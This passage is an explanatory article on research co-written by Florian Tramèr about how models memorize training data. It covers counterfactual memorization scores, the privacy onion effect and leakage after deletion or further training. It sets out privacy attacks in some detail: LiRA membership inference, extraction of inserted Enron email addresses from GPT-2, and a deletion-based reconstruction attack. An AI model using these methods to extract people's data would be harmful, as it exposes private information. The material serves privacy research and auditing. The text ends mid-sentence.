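# Florian Tramèr's joint work on how models memorize and forget training examples

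## What memorization means and how leakage is tested

In machine learning, memorization is a model's dependence on one particular training example rather than on patterns that many examples share. A model that has learned what dogs look like from thousands of photographs doesn't depend on any single one. If the same model labels one strange photograph correctly only because that photograph was in its training data, it has memorized the photograph. This matters for privacy because people who can query a model can sometimes recover some of its training data. Researchers have extracted phone numbers and usernames from language models this way. Anyone responsible for a model trained on sensitive data therefore needs to know which training examples can leak, and whether the same examples remain at risk when the data changes or training continues.

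Three papers take different approaches to this problem. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (online December 2021, NeurIPS 2023), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues score each training document by how its presence changes the model. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (June 2022, NeurIPS 2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues delete the most exposed examples and test again. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (July 2022, ICLR 2023), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues test whether examples from early in training stop leaking later.

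Florian Tramèr co-wrote all three papers, whose lead authors are Chiyuan Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Jagielski. He is an assistant professor of computer science at ETH Zürich, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr* and Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*, a profile in his own words. The Foresight profile adds that he runs a research group there called the SPY Lab. He took his doctorate at Stanford under Dan Boneh and then spent a year at Google Brain, and the forgetting paper lists him under Google. That paper has eleven authors, and the other two have six each. Only Tramèr and the three lead authors are on all three papers, and the findings belong to each group as a whole.

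### Why a good model memorizes at all

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that memorization is not a fault that better training should remove. Both Zhang and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues draw on his account.

Feldman starts with how real data is distributed. A large collection of bird photographs contains a few very common kinds of picture, such as a sparrow on a branch, and many rare kinds, such as a kiwi at night. Statisticians call the rare kinds the long tail, and in any finite sample many of them appear exactly once. The rest of the data doesn't help with these, so a model can label the next kiwi at night correctly only if it has memorized the label of the first. Some one-off pictures are useless because they are mislabeled or belong to a kind that will never recur. The model can't tell these from the useful ones, since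 each is a single odd picture, so it has to memorize them all to get the best accuracy.

In Feldman's model, a learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ times the number of one-off examples it gets wrong in its training set. τ₁ is the expected real-world frequency of a kind of example that appears exactly once in the training set. With a long tail and n training examples, τ₁ is on the order of 1/n. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images contains 10,000 one-off images and τ₁ is 1/50,000. A learner that gets half of the one-offs wrong then has an expected accuracy at least 10 percentage points below the best achievable. If the tail is thin, so that every kind of image is either common or extremely rare, τ₁ is close to zero and memorization barely improves accuracy. Accuracy and privacy therefore conflict only for certain data distributions.

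Feldman also gave a measurable definition of memorization. A model memorizes a training example's label to the extent that removing the example from the training set lowers the probability that the model outputs that label. Zhang and colleagues later applied this definition to language models and called it counterfactual memorization.

By 2021, researchers largely agreed on which training examples leak. As Carlini and colleagues summarize the earlier work, privacy attacks seldom succeed on the average training example, and leakage concentrates on a small fraction of outliers, which are examples unlike most others, such as odd or mislabelled images. This fits Feldman's account well, since an ordinary picture of a dog has hundreds of near-substitutes in the data and the model would behave much the same without it. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to find and remove the outliers. Testing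 whether this works requires a way to measure leakage one example at a time.

### Membership inference

Researchers usually test for leakage with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the example, but confirming that it was in the training data can still cause harm. If a clinic trains a model on the records of its HIV patients, confirming that someone's record was included reveals a diagnosis. Reza Shokri and colleagues brought the attack to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017). It has since become the most common way to measure privacy, partly because it is simple and works on many kinds of data. It is also used in more ambitious attacks, such as those that extract training text.

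Early versions of the attack relied on the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. If the loss was below a fixed threshold, the attacker guessed "member". But Jagielski and colleagues explain that examples differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. Many have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, and some have a high loss even when it did. An attacker who uses one threshold for every example therefore flags the easy ones and misses the hard ones. Better attacks set a separate threshold for each example, which requires knowing how models behave on it both when they have trained on it and when they haven't.

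The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) does this directly. Carlini, Tramèr and others introduced it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), and the onion paper uses it throughout. It has four steps.

1. Draw many random subsets of the data and train a model on each. In the onion paper each example enters a subset with probability one half, so for any chosen example about half of the models are IN models, whose training data contained it, and the rest are OUT models, whose training data did not.
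2. Feed the example to every model and record the logit gap. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives to each possible label before it converts them into probabilities, and the gap is the highest score minus the second highest. A large gap means a confident prediction.
3. Fit a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, to the gaps from the IN models and another to the gaps from the OUT models.
4. Feed the example to the target model, the one under attack, and compute how likely its gap is under each curve. If the IN curve makes the observed value likelier, guess "member".

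In an invented example, the IN models have an average gap of 5 on a strange photograph and the OUT models have an average gap of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target model's gap is 4, which is one standard deviation from the IN mean and three from the OUT mean. The ratio of the two likelihoods is e^(−0.5) / e^(−4.5) = e⁴, so the observed gap is about 55 times more likely if the model trained on the photograph than if it did not.

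An ordinary photograph of a dog might have an IN mean of 5.2 and an OUT mean of 5.0, again with standard deviations of 1. The target model's gap is 5.5, higher than before, so a single threshold would rate this photograph as the more likely member of the two. But the likelihood ratio is only about 1.08, which tells the attacker almost nothing, because models are confident about this dog whether or not they were trained on it.

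Step 1 takes a lot of compute, but the method is practical because the same models can be used for every example in the dataset. Whoever runs LiRA must train models much like the target on similar data. A company auditing its own model can do that easily, while an outsider would have to gather the data and guess the training recipe. LiRA's results are therefore closer to what a well-equipped attacker could find out than to what a casual one will.

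### What counts as a successful attack

An example's attack success rate is the share of many freshly trained models for which the attacker correctly guesses whether the example was in the training subset. Each example is equally likely to be in or out, so blind guessing succeeds 50% of the time. Attack advantage is twice the success rate minus one, so blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. For the strange photograph above, the two bell curves overlap so little that the attack succeeds about 98% of the time, an advantage of 0.95. For the dog, it succeeds about 54% of the time, an advantage of 0.08.

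An attack's average success rate over a whole dataset can be badly misleading. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows this by comparing two attacks with the same average. To illustrate with different numbers, suppose that 10,000 people are in the training data and 10,000 are not. One attacker recognizes 100 of the members with certainty and tosses a coin for everyone else. A second attacker is never certain but is right 50.25% of the time on each person. Both have an average success rate of 50.25% and an advantage of 0.005, which sounds harmless. But the first attacker can name 100 members without a mistake, while the second wrongly flags about 99 people for every 100 members flagged correctly, which makes the resulting list too unreliable to act on.

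The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate distinguishes the two attackers. It is the share of real training examples that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few others. If the limit on false positives is 0.01%, or one person in 10,000, the first attacker still identifies 1% of the members and the second about 0.01%, the same as chance. Researchers often plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold (a ROC curve) and look at the far left, where false positives are rare. Most of the members identified there are outliers. At a limit of 0.01%, a threshold set for the strange photograph alone would still identify it in about 61% of the models that trained on it, compared with roughly 0.02% for the dog. The measure's drawback is that it relies on small counts. With 10,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.01% is one person,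 so a single unlucky case changes it.

### Canaries and exposure

Some testers plant artificial examples, called canaries, in the training data rather than relying on outliers already there. They then check whether the canaries can be detected. A canary for a language model might be a string of random words. General knowledge of the language does not help predict a random string, so a model that predicts it unusually well must have learned it from the training data. The tester also knows exactly how often and when in training the canary appeared, which is seldom the case for natural text.

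Exposure is a measure, in bits, of how much easier a canary has become to guess because the model was trained on it. The tester first fixes a large set of candidates in the same format, plants one at random, and after training ranks all of them by the model's loss, with the lowest loss first. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

Suppose there are 1,048,576 (2^20) candidates. A canary in first place has an exposure of 20 bits, and an attacker who tries candidates in order of loss would guess it on the first attempt. In 1,024th place its exposure is 10 bits. Halfway down the list it is 1 bit, about what one would expect for a string the model has never seen. Some strings are easier than others for any language model, so Jagielski and colleagues first subtract each string's average loss under reference models trained without canaries. The OUT models in LiRA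 serve the same purpose.

Planted examples can also help estimate leakage near the worst case. A test on typical data measures average leakage, which understates the risk to the people most exposed. Jagielski and colleagues therefore build examples that a model can get right only by memorizing them. How close their estimate comes to the worst case depends on the examples and attack they choose.

### Guarantees and deletion

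In all of these tests, a successful attack proves that a model leaks, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one example can change a trained model's behaviour. In its basic form, it requires that, for any two datasets that differ in one example, the probability of any training outcome differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This limits how well any possible membership inference attack can do. With ε = 1, no attack can be right more than about 73% of the time on an example that is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, or identify more than about 0.027% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

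A strong differential privacy guarantee usually reduces a model's accuracy. Feldman's argument explains why, since a model that can barely depend on any single example cannot learn from one-off cases. The guarantee also covers ordinary examples that were never at much risk. Carlini and colleagues ask whether removing only the examples that are easy to memorize could replace this uniform protection.

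Machine unlearning has the narrower aim of removing an example's influence from a trained model, typically because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR have made such requests a practical concern. The exact method is to retrain the model without the example. Approximate methods adjust the existing model, which takes less computation but leaves it uncertain how much influence remains. After perfect unlearning, the model is what it would have been without the example, so no attack aimed at that example can succeed. The guarantee does not protect the other people in the dataset.

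## Scoring how much each training example was memorized

Researchers can look for memorized text by generating a lot of output from a language model and searching the training data for matching passages. These searches mostly find familiar phrases, public facts and page templates, because these occur many times in the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that near-duplicate documents account for a large majority of the matches. Earlier researchers had to filter out these duplicates with rules of thumb. Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which holds general knowledge such as grammar and facts, from episodic memory, which holds the details of single events. A language model needs something like semantic memory, and the privacy problem lies mostly in the episodic kind, but counting copied passages doesn't distinguish between them.

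Counterfactual memorization separates them by comparing IN and OUT models. For a training document x,

mem(x) = (expected performance on x of models trained with x) − (expected performance on x of models trained without x).

The expectations average over random choices of the other training documents and over the randomness of training. Performance here means per-token accuracy, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. This accuracy is the share of tokens that the model's top prediction gets right when it is given the true text before each one.

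Suppose, using invented numbers, that the IN models predict 80% of the tokens in a garbled telegram correctly and the OUT models predict 25%. The telegram's score is the difference, 0.55. If the IN models reach 93% on a template page and the OUT models reach 90%, the page scores only 0.03. A search for copied text would be far more likely to flag the template.

### One set of models for every document

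Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on its own random 25% of the documents. Any given document is in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models provide a score for every document. The most direct test would be to train two models that differ in a single document, but two million documents would require two million pairs, and chance differences between training runs can be larger than the effect of one document. If accuracy on a document varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (again an invented figure), a single pair would give a score with a standard error of about 7 points, while 100 IN and 300 OUT models would reduce the error to about 0.6 points.

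The three datasets were RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and the English part of Wiki40B (Wikipedia articles), each cut to its first 2.1 million documents. The models had about 112 million parameters and trained for 60 epochs, or passes through their data, which is much longer than usual. Accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five epochs. By the end, the RealNews models correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their own training documents and 31.1% in the validation documents, which were kept out of training. This gap implies an average memorization score of roughly 0.16, and the gaps for the other two datasets are nearly the same.

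Fewer than 400 models would have been enough. On every dataset, the ranking from 192 models had a rank correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400. This figure is slightly inflated because the 192 models were among the 400. But rankings from sets with no models in common also agreed closely, and the agreement was levelling off near 1 by 96 models.

### Which documents score high

These RealNews documents show the range of scores:

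| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| Announcement by the American Jewish Congress, entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| Acknowledgement of traditional landowners, in English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| Recipe for pork and wonton soup, with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| Report on a Texas student whose school withdrew a suspension | 0.28 |
| Notice of new stock options for Digital Realty Trust | 0.036 |
| The same notice with Abercrombie & Fitch filled in | 0.036 |

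The highest-scoring examples are mostly text that is unusual in form. Whole websites with unusual text also score high, including a site of television listings and the United Nations Digital Library, probably because many of the library's documents are multilingual. Next come reports of specific events, which Zhang and colleagues most wanted to distinguish from common knowledge. A high score doesn't mean that a document is sensitive. The soup recipe, for example, is public, so a tester looking for private information would still have to read the top-ranked documents.

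The hardest documents score low because even the IN models fail to learn them. If the IN models predict 12% of a garbled page and the OUT models predict 8%, the page scores 0.04, about the same as a boilerplate notice that every model predicts well. The highest scores occur among documents of medium difficulty. Distinguishing the two kinds of low score requires looking at the accuracies as well as the difference between them.

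Repetition lowers the score for a different reason. When a document has near-duplicates, many of its OUT models have trained on at least one of them. With ten near-duplicates and a 25% chance of including each, only about 6% of the OUT models (0.75¹⁰) have trained on none. Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, and among these the score had a correlation of −0.39 with the number of near-duplicates. Verbatim copying, by contrast, becomes more common with repetition. But a model may also reproduce a rare, high-scoring document given a suitable prompt, so the two measures aren't opposites.

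Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal under tighter control in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on strings from an artificial language and followed three strings of different frequency. By a fixed loss threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. By the counterfactual measure, the order was reversed, because the model can already learn most of what a frequent string contains from the rest of the data.

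### Influence on other texts

The same models can also show how one training document changes predictions on a different text. The counterfactual influence of a training document x on a text x′ is

infl(x ⇒ x′) = (expected performance on x′ of models trained with x) − (expected performance on x′ of models trained without x).

A training document's memorization score is its influence on itself. For most validation documents in RealNews, no single training document has an influence much above zero. Training documents with more influence are usually copies of the validation document. A Reuters report about archaeologists in an Israeli cave had an influence of 0.38 on a validation document with identical text, whose web address differed only in starting with "http" instead of "https". The influence was 0.12 between two outlets' versions of a story about Pope Benedict XVI, and 0.04 between two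 reports of the same turkey recall. Zhang and colleagues could see no relation between the paired texts when the influence was below 0.02. Because the training and validation sets overlap in this way, accuracy on the validation set somewhat overstates how well the models handle new text.

A document needs a fairly high memorization score to have much influence on other text, but those with the highest scores have little. Above a score of 0.4, a document's largest influence on any validation text drops markedly. Many of these documents are low-quality text with nothing that would help the model on other text, like the useless one-off examples in Feldman's account. The evidence is incomplete because the validation sets are much smaller than the training sets and may lack a related document.

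Research on influence also shows that testers who check only the documents with the highest memorization scores can miss others that are easier to extract. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on random halves of a small set of questions and answers. Some records were unique, and others had four near-duplicates, each with one token of the answer swapped. The memorization score, measured by loss rather than accuracy, averaged 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. But when the researchers prompted the models with only the questions, the output matched the true answers more closely for the records with near-duplicates (0.36 against 0.07 on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap that runs from 0 to 1).

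Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at the influence of every training record on the record being scored. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. When this ratio is close to 1, a low score may be due to near-duplicates.

### What a high score says about leakage

The score compares averages over many models, so calculating it requires the full dataset and the means to train on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider the method's own privacy risk low. The tester also supplies the correct text before every token, which an outsider trying to recover an unknown document cannot do. A score of 0.65 means that training on the document raised token accuracy by 65 percentage points under these conditions, not that the model has a 65% chance of outputting the document.

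A large gap between IN and OUT models helps with membership inference, since LiRA exploits the same kind of difference. But successful membership inference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can extract the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to one billion parameters on C4. They took the 1,000 documents that LiRA marked most confidently as training data for a 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were actual members. They then tried to extract these members by prompting the model with the first 50 tokens and asking for the next 50. Even for the easiest member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. But this model had made only one pass through its data. In another run of the same size, membership inference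 grew more successful over ten epochs, so the extraction result may not hold for models trained for 60.

There is also no simple way to scale the scores up to larger models. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models leaked more when the amount of training data stayed fixed, but found no steady trend when the data grew in proportion to the model. The 400-model experiments used models and datasets orders of magnitude smaller than those of modern commercial systems.

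*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* examines whether chat models that memorize text better also leak more personal information. Researchers fine-tuned language models on invented biographies containing personal details, trained them to follow instructions, and then tried to obtain the details through conversation. Better verbatim memorization did not necessarily lead to more leakage. Leakage also depended on how well a model could process what it had learned, and a smaller model that did this better could leak more than a larger one.

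Further training can increase leakage even when it adds no new private data. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that rewarding chat models for correct answers to harmless factual questions made it much easier to extract real email addresses that the models had at first refused to give out. The addresses came from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Leakage rose in all three models tested, which had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, and the absolute increase was greatest in the largest model. A tester who relied on the earlier refusals would have underestimated what the models had stored. Memorization scores are useful here because they don't depend on whether a model refuses to answer, but they can't predict how much it will reveal in conversation.

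One can also object that the score does not measure memorization. If models fit all their training examples perfectly, the IN term is always 1 and the score depends only on how badly the OUT models do. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the version for image classifiers measures generalization, or how well the rest of the data predicts the example. It proposes measuring how accurately a network can predict random labels, which no pattern in the data could explain. The objection is weaker for the language models above, because their IN accuracy was far from perfect and differed between documents.

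Ghosh and colleagues raise a more serious problem for those models. An OUT model's loss on a document falls while the model learns the language, then rises once it overfits other texts. The ordinary score counts this rise as memorization of the document. Their stricter measure, contextual memorization, uses the OUT models' lowest loss at any epoch. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for about 55 epochs after accuracy on unseen text began to fall, so part of each score probably comes from the OUT models getting worse.

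### Scores that need fewer models

Training 400 models was feasible when each had 112 million parameters, but for a commercial model even one extra training run may cost too much. Several newer methods avoid most of this expense by measuring a slightly different quantity.

Two models are enough for the Target Reference Advantage of Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*. They split the data into random halves, train one model on each, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to each token of a record:

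advantage = log(probability under the model trained on the record) − log(probability under the other model).

If the first model gives a digit of a phone number a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.1, the advantage is log 5, or about 1.6. Patterns present in both halves of the data cancel out. The advantage can pick out the sensitive words within a document, whereas a score for the whole document would average them with everything else. But the two models were trained on different halves of the data, so they differ by more than the one record, and a single pair can't average out the chance variation between training runs. The advantage is therefore a noisier measure of one record's effect.

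Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used it, along with other scores, on invented job applications in which a hidden rule determined each applicant's portal number. A model whose training stopped at the lowest validation loss memorized almost nothing when the rule was easy to learn, but tied the numbers to individual applicants when the rule was too hard. Feldman's account would predict this, since the other applications no longer helped the model work out the number.

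Another approach needs no retraining. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) split a training text into a prefix and a suffix. They divide the probability of the suffix after its own prefix by its average probability after thousands of random prefixes from the training data. "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" has a ratio of only 3, because the model also gives the name a fair probability after other prefixes. An obscure line of code about sea zones has a ratio above 4,000. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that a standard extraction test would classify as memorized were merely common.

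In one benchmark, about 40% of the sequences were common in this sense, although each occurred only once in the training data. Liu and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence that this can happen in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained on*. They removed the texts that a model had completed and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed many of them word for word, helped by near-duplicates and even short overlaps. However, the ratio agrees only moderately with counterfactual memorization, with a correlation of 0.71 on just 50 text pairs. Tiwari and colleagues recommend the ratio for ranking texts and have not adapted it to models with chat training.

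For classifiers and regression models, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate which examples LiRA would expose from one trained model. In linear regression their estimate of how much an example's loss would rise without it is

2e²h / (1 − h),

where e is the model's error on the example and h is its leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far its features pull the model's prediction towards its own label. An example is most at risk if it is both unusual and hard to fit. For a neural network, the researchers apply the corresponding formula to the last layer only. This is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 models they used for LiRA, but it misses many exposed examples. The 5% of CIFAR-10 images with the highest estimates included about 63% of the 1% most vulnerable to LiRA, compared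 with 54% for a ranking by loss alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, the share was 37%.

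## Removing the most exposed examples and testing again

Carlini and colleagues deleted the most exposed images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and retrained. These are two standard datasets, each with 50,000 small training images, sorted into 10 and 100 categories respectively. If an image's exposure depended only on the image, the remaining images would be as hard to attack as before.

The researchers scored every image with LiRA, the attack that compares IN and OUT models, and averaged the results over 200,000 models. Each model took 16 seconds of GPU time to train, so the whole run used about 1,000 GPU-hours. They then deleted the 5,000 images with the highest attack success rates, most of them outliers. They trained new models on random halves of the remaining 45,000 images and attacked again. The new models were at most two percentage points less accurate than the old ones.

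At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack's true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.5% before the deletion. It was only 0.1% among the 45,000 images that would remain, so the researchers expected 0.1% afterwards. They found 0.6%, a reduction by a factor of 2.5 rather than 15. Each model was trained on half of the 45,000 images, so the attacker identified about 135 of 22,500 members instead of the expected 23, while wrongly flagging about two non-members. On CIFAR-100, the reduction also fell well short of the expected factor of five. The researchers named this the onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed examples exposes another layer that had been safe.

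The expected figure of 0.1% may be somewhat too low. Carlini and colleagues calculated it with the threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 0.01% on all 50,000 images. LiRA gives extreme scores mainly to outliers, so the deleted images probably also caused most of the false positives. The same threshold would then have given a rate below 0.01% on the other 45,000 images, and resetting it to 0.01% would account for part of the gap. But the attack's success rate also rose sharply on some individual images, and those rates don't depend on a shared threshold.

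### Explanations that failed

If the scores were noisy, the deletion would have missed some highly exposed images, which would then have shown up in the second test. Carlini and colleagues checked for noise by scoring the images twice, with two separate sets of 100,000 models. The two rounds of scores had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same both times.

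The researchers also tested whether the result came from the second dataset being 10% smaller, since a model trained on less data may depend more on each example. When they deleted 5,000 random images instead, or the 5,000 least exposed, the attack worked about as well as it had on the full dataset.

A network might also have a limited capacity for memorizing, and deleting the images might have freed some of it for others. To test this, the researchers replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labeled CIFAR-100 images, whose labels a model can learn only by memorizing. The remaining CIFAR-10 images still became more exposed than expected.

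Duplicates were another possible explanation for the onion effect, since CIFAR-10 contains many near-identical pictures, but the effect persisted after the researchers removed 5,275 of them. Deduplication did make some images much easier to attack. For the five images most affected, deleting one or two duplicates raised the attack advantage by 0.42 on average. These images had been harder to attack because many of their OUT models had trained on a duplicate, which is also why near-duplicate documents get low memorization scores. But a company wouldn't protect a record by copying it if both copies always entered or left the data together, because the attacker would then have to distinguish two copies from none, which is easier than distinguishing one from none.

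Deleting 5,000 images at once might miss some that become exposed only as others are deleted. The researchers therefore deleted 100 images, rescored the rest, and repeated this 50 times. The result was almost identical, and more than 80% of the images deleted in one step were also deleted in the gradual version. They ran their tests of alternative explanations only on CIFAR-10, because training so many models takes a lot of compute.

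### How one image masks another

Carlini and colleagues illustrate their explanation with the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. It separates two classes with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Only those nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary.

Suppose one class has examples at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the other has examples at 7, 8 and 9. The boundary is at 5, halfway between 3 and 7, and removing the example at 2 would not move it. If someone removes the example at 3 instead, the boundary moves to 4.5, halfway between 2 and 7. It now depends on the example at 2 and can reveal it. Neural networks work very differently, so this only illustrates how an example's exposure can depend on its neighbours.

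To look for such neighbours among the images, the researchers defined a score for how removing a training image x affects the privacy of another image x′:

PrivInf(Remove(x) ⇒ x′) = probability that the attack on x′ is correct, given that the model was not trained on x.

The score adapts counterfactual influence by measuring attack success instead of the model's accuracy. Calculating it requires no models beyond those already trained for LiRA. If the attack on x′ is right 66% of the time overall but 70% of the time on models trained without x, then including x in the training data makes x′ harder to attack. For each target, the researchers ranked all the training images by this score, deleted the highest-ranked ones and retrained.

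The researchers started with the ten images whose exposure had risen most after the original deletion, leaving out any with duplicates. Deleting all 5,000 images had raised the average attack advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 most influential images for each target raised it by 0.22, more than half as much. They then repeated the test on two other groups of ten.

| Target images | Advantage before | After deleting 25 influential images |
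|---|---|---|
| Most affected by the original deletion | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Initially safe (advantage below 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The masking is therefore local, and 25 images, or 0.05% of the dataset, can account for much of an image's protection. The CIFAR-100 images may have given no protection because they had too little in common with the CIFAR-10 images to mask them. Carlini and colleagues describe the effect as limited to a second layer of outliers, but the advantage rose more for the safe images than for the random ones, and reached 0.22 for some of them. Ten images per group are too few to show how common such cases are.

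The explanation is also incomplete, because over 40% of the increase for the most affected images remains after accounting for the 25 deletions. PrivInf measures the effect of removing one image at a time, so it can miss images that mask a target only as a group. If a picture has two close substitutes, for example, deleting only one of them may change little. The researchers also did not find a way to tell from the pictures alone which ones mask which.

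### Extracting e-mail addresses from language models

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues looked for the onion effect in language models. They tested for extraction, a more direct harm than membership inference. They fine-tuned their main model, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted e-mail addresses from the Enron corpus, each only once. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and searched its output for addresses from the training data.

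The researchers deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses they hadn't extracted before. After four rounds of deletion and retraining, the prompts produced no more. The researchers had the model choose the most likely next token every time, and they note that other prompts or random sampling might have revealed more addresses.

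Chance differences between training runs could also expose new addresses, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the unchanged data. In all five comparisons, the models retrained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses than the models trained on unchanged data. But deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, whereas deleting random images from CIFAR-10 had no such effect. Some of the leakage may therefore come from any change to the data, rather than from removing the most exposed addresses.

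The newly extracted addresses were already much more predictable to the original model than the addresses that never leaked, so a small change was enough to make them leak. This suggests that an auditor could find many such addresses in advance by checking how predictable each one is to the model, instead of only recording which ones it outputs.

Adding addresses to the training set also exposed more of those already in it. The researchers fine-tuned ten models on increasingly large sets, from 10% to 100% of the addresses, with each set containing all the smaller ones. When they sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of the addresses and 283 from the model trained on all of them. The number extracted from a fixed earlier group also rose, by a factor of up to about 7.5, so the increase was not only because there were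 more addresses to find. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses leaked more of the earlier ones, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share the same ten models.

Some addresses did not leak right after the model trained on them, but leaked after it trained on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments. Whether an address leaked later depended on the new text. When they repeated the later training with different text, seven times for each of four addresses, the address became extractable in only about 36% of the runs. The trigger was mostly text that shared names with the address. After the researchers removed such text and retrained, 167 of 177 affected addresses no longer leaked. An audit of only the latest training data would miss these leaks, because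 the exposed address may come from a much earlier stage.

### What one person's deletion can do to others

An audit's result holds only for the dataset and model tested. Suppose a company tells its customers how exposed they are, and those most at risk ask it to delete their data. Retraining the model without that data may expose customers the company had told were safe. Carlini and colleagues also warn against using a failed membership inference attack as evidence that a model has unlearned a record. The attack may fail only because other records mask that one, and may succeed once those records are removed.

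An attacker could exploit this to expose a particular person by choosing which records to have deleted. The attacker would need some control over the deletions, for instance by contributing records and later withdrawing them. Ordinary requests are probably less dangerous, as deleting random images made little difference on CIFAR-10. Deletion also protects the people whose records are gone. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) still recommend removing vulnerable examples and retraining for this reason, but leave the possible new risks to future work.

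*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple example that retraining from scratch does not remove the danger to people whose data remains. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries: 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The median is 40,000. Alice, who earns 60,000, then has her salary deleted. The company now publishes the lower of the two middle values among the four remaining salaries, which reveals the 30,000 salary of someone who did not request a deletion.

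An exact median reveals someone's salary even before a deletion, so Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result. They construct a task that an algorithm can perform once with differential privacy, but for which exact retraining after a few deletions lets an attacker reconstruct almost the entire dataset. A simpler version of the attack, which needs many more deletions, shows how this can happen:

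1. A company holds a collection of numbers and publishes approximately how many of them occur a number of times that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has contributed many copies of every number, always a multiple of three, and wants to know which numbers other people contributed. Each of those occurs at most once among the other people's data.
2. The attacker picks some numbers and deletes two of their own copies of each. The remainder is now 2 if someone else contributed the number and 1 if nobody did, so the published count gives the approximate total of chosen numbers that other people hold.
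3. Deleting one more copy of each restores the multiples of three, and the attacker can ask about a different selection. Enough of these counts reveal the other people's data.

This attacker sees a new result after every deletion, whereas someone who sees only the final model can still observe the onion effect. The task is also artificial, so the proof does not show that ordinary models leak this badly. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces the problem to the usual definition of unlearning, which requires the right output after a deletion but does not limit what that output reveals.

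Seeing both the old and new models helps an attacker in practice too. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) points out that people who request deletions often have this access and can compare the two models to infer whose data remains in the training set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning algorithms and found that attacks on the remaining data became more accurate after unlearning. An attack that compared both models was up to 12% more accurate than one that did not.

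### Remedies without a formal guarantee

Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences are unlikely to work unless models are trained with rigorous privacy guarantees. Differential privacy avoids the onion effect in one important respect, because its limit on each example's influence holds for any dataset, including one from which other people have withdrawn their data. But the experiments tested only the removal of examples, so they can't rule out every defence that lacks such a guarantee.

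Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, tried keeping the exposed records but reducing their weight. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a score t, the difference between its average IN and OUT results divided by their combined spread. They then multiplied the image's contribution to each training update by

w = e^(−max(0, 2t − 2))

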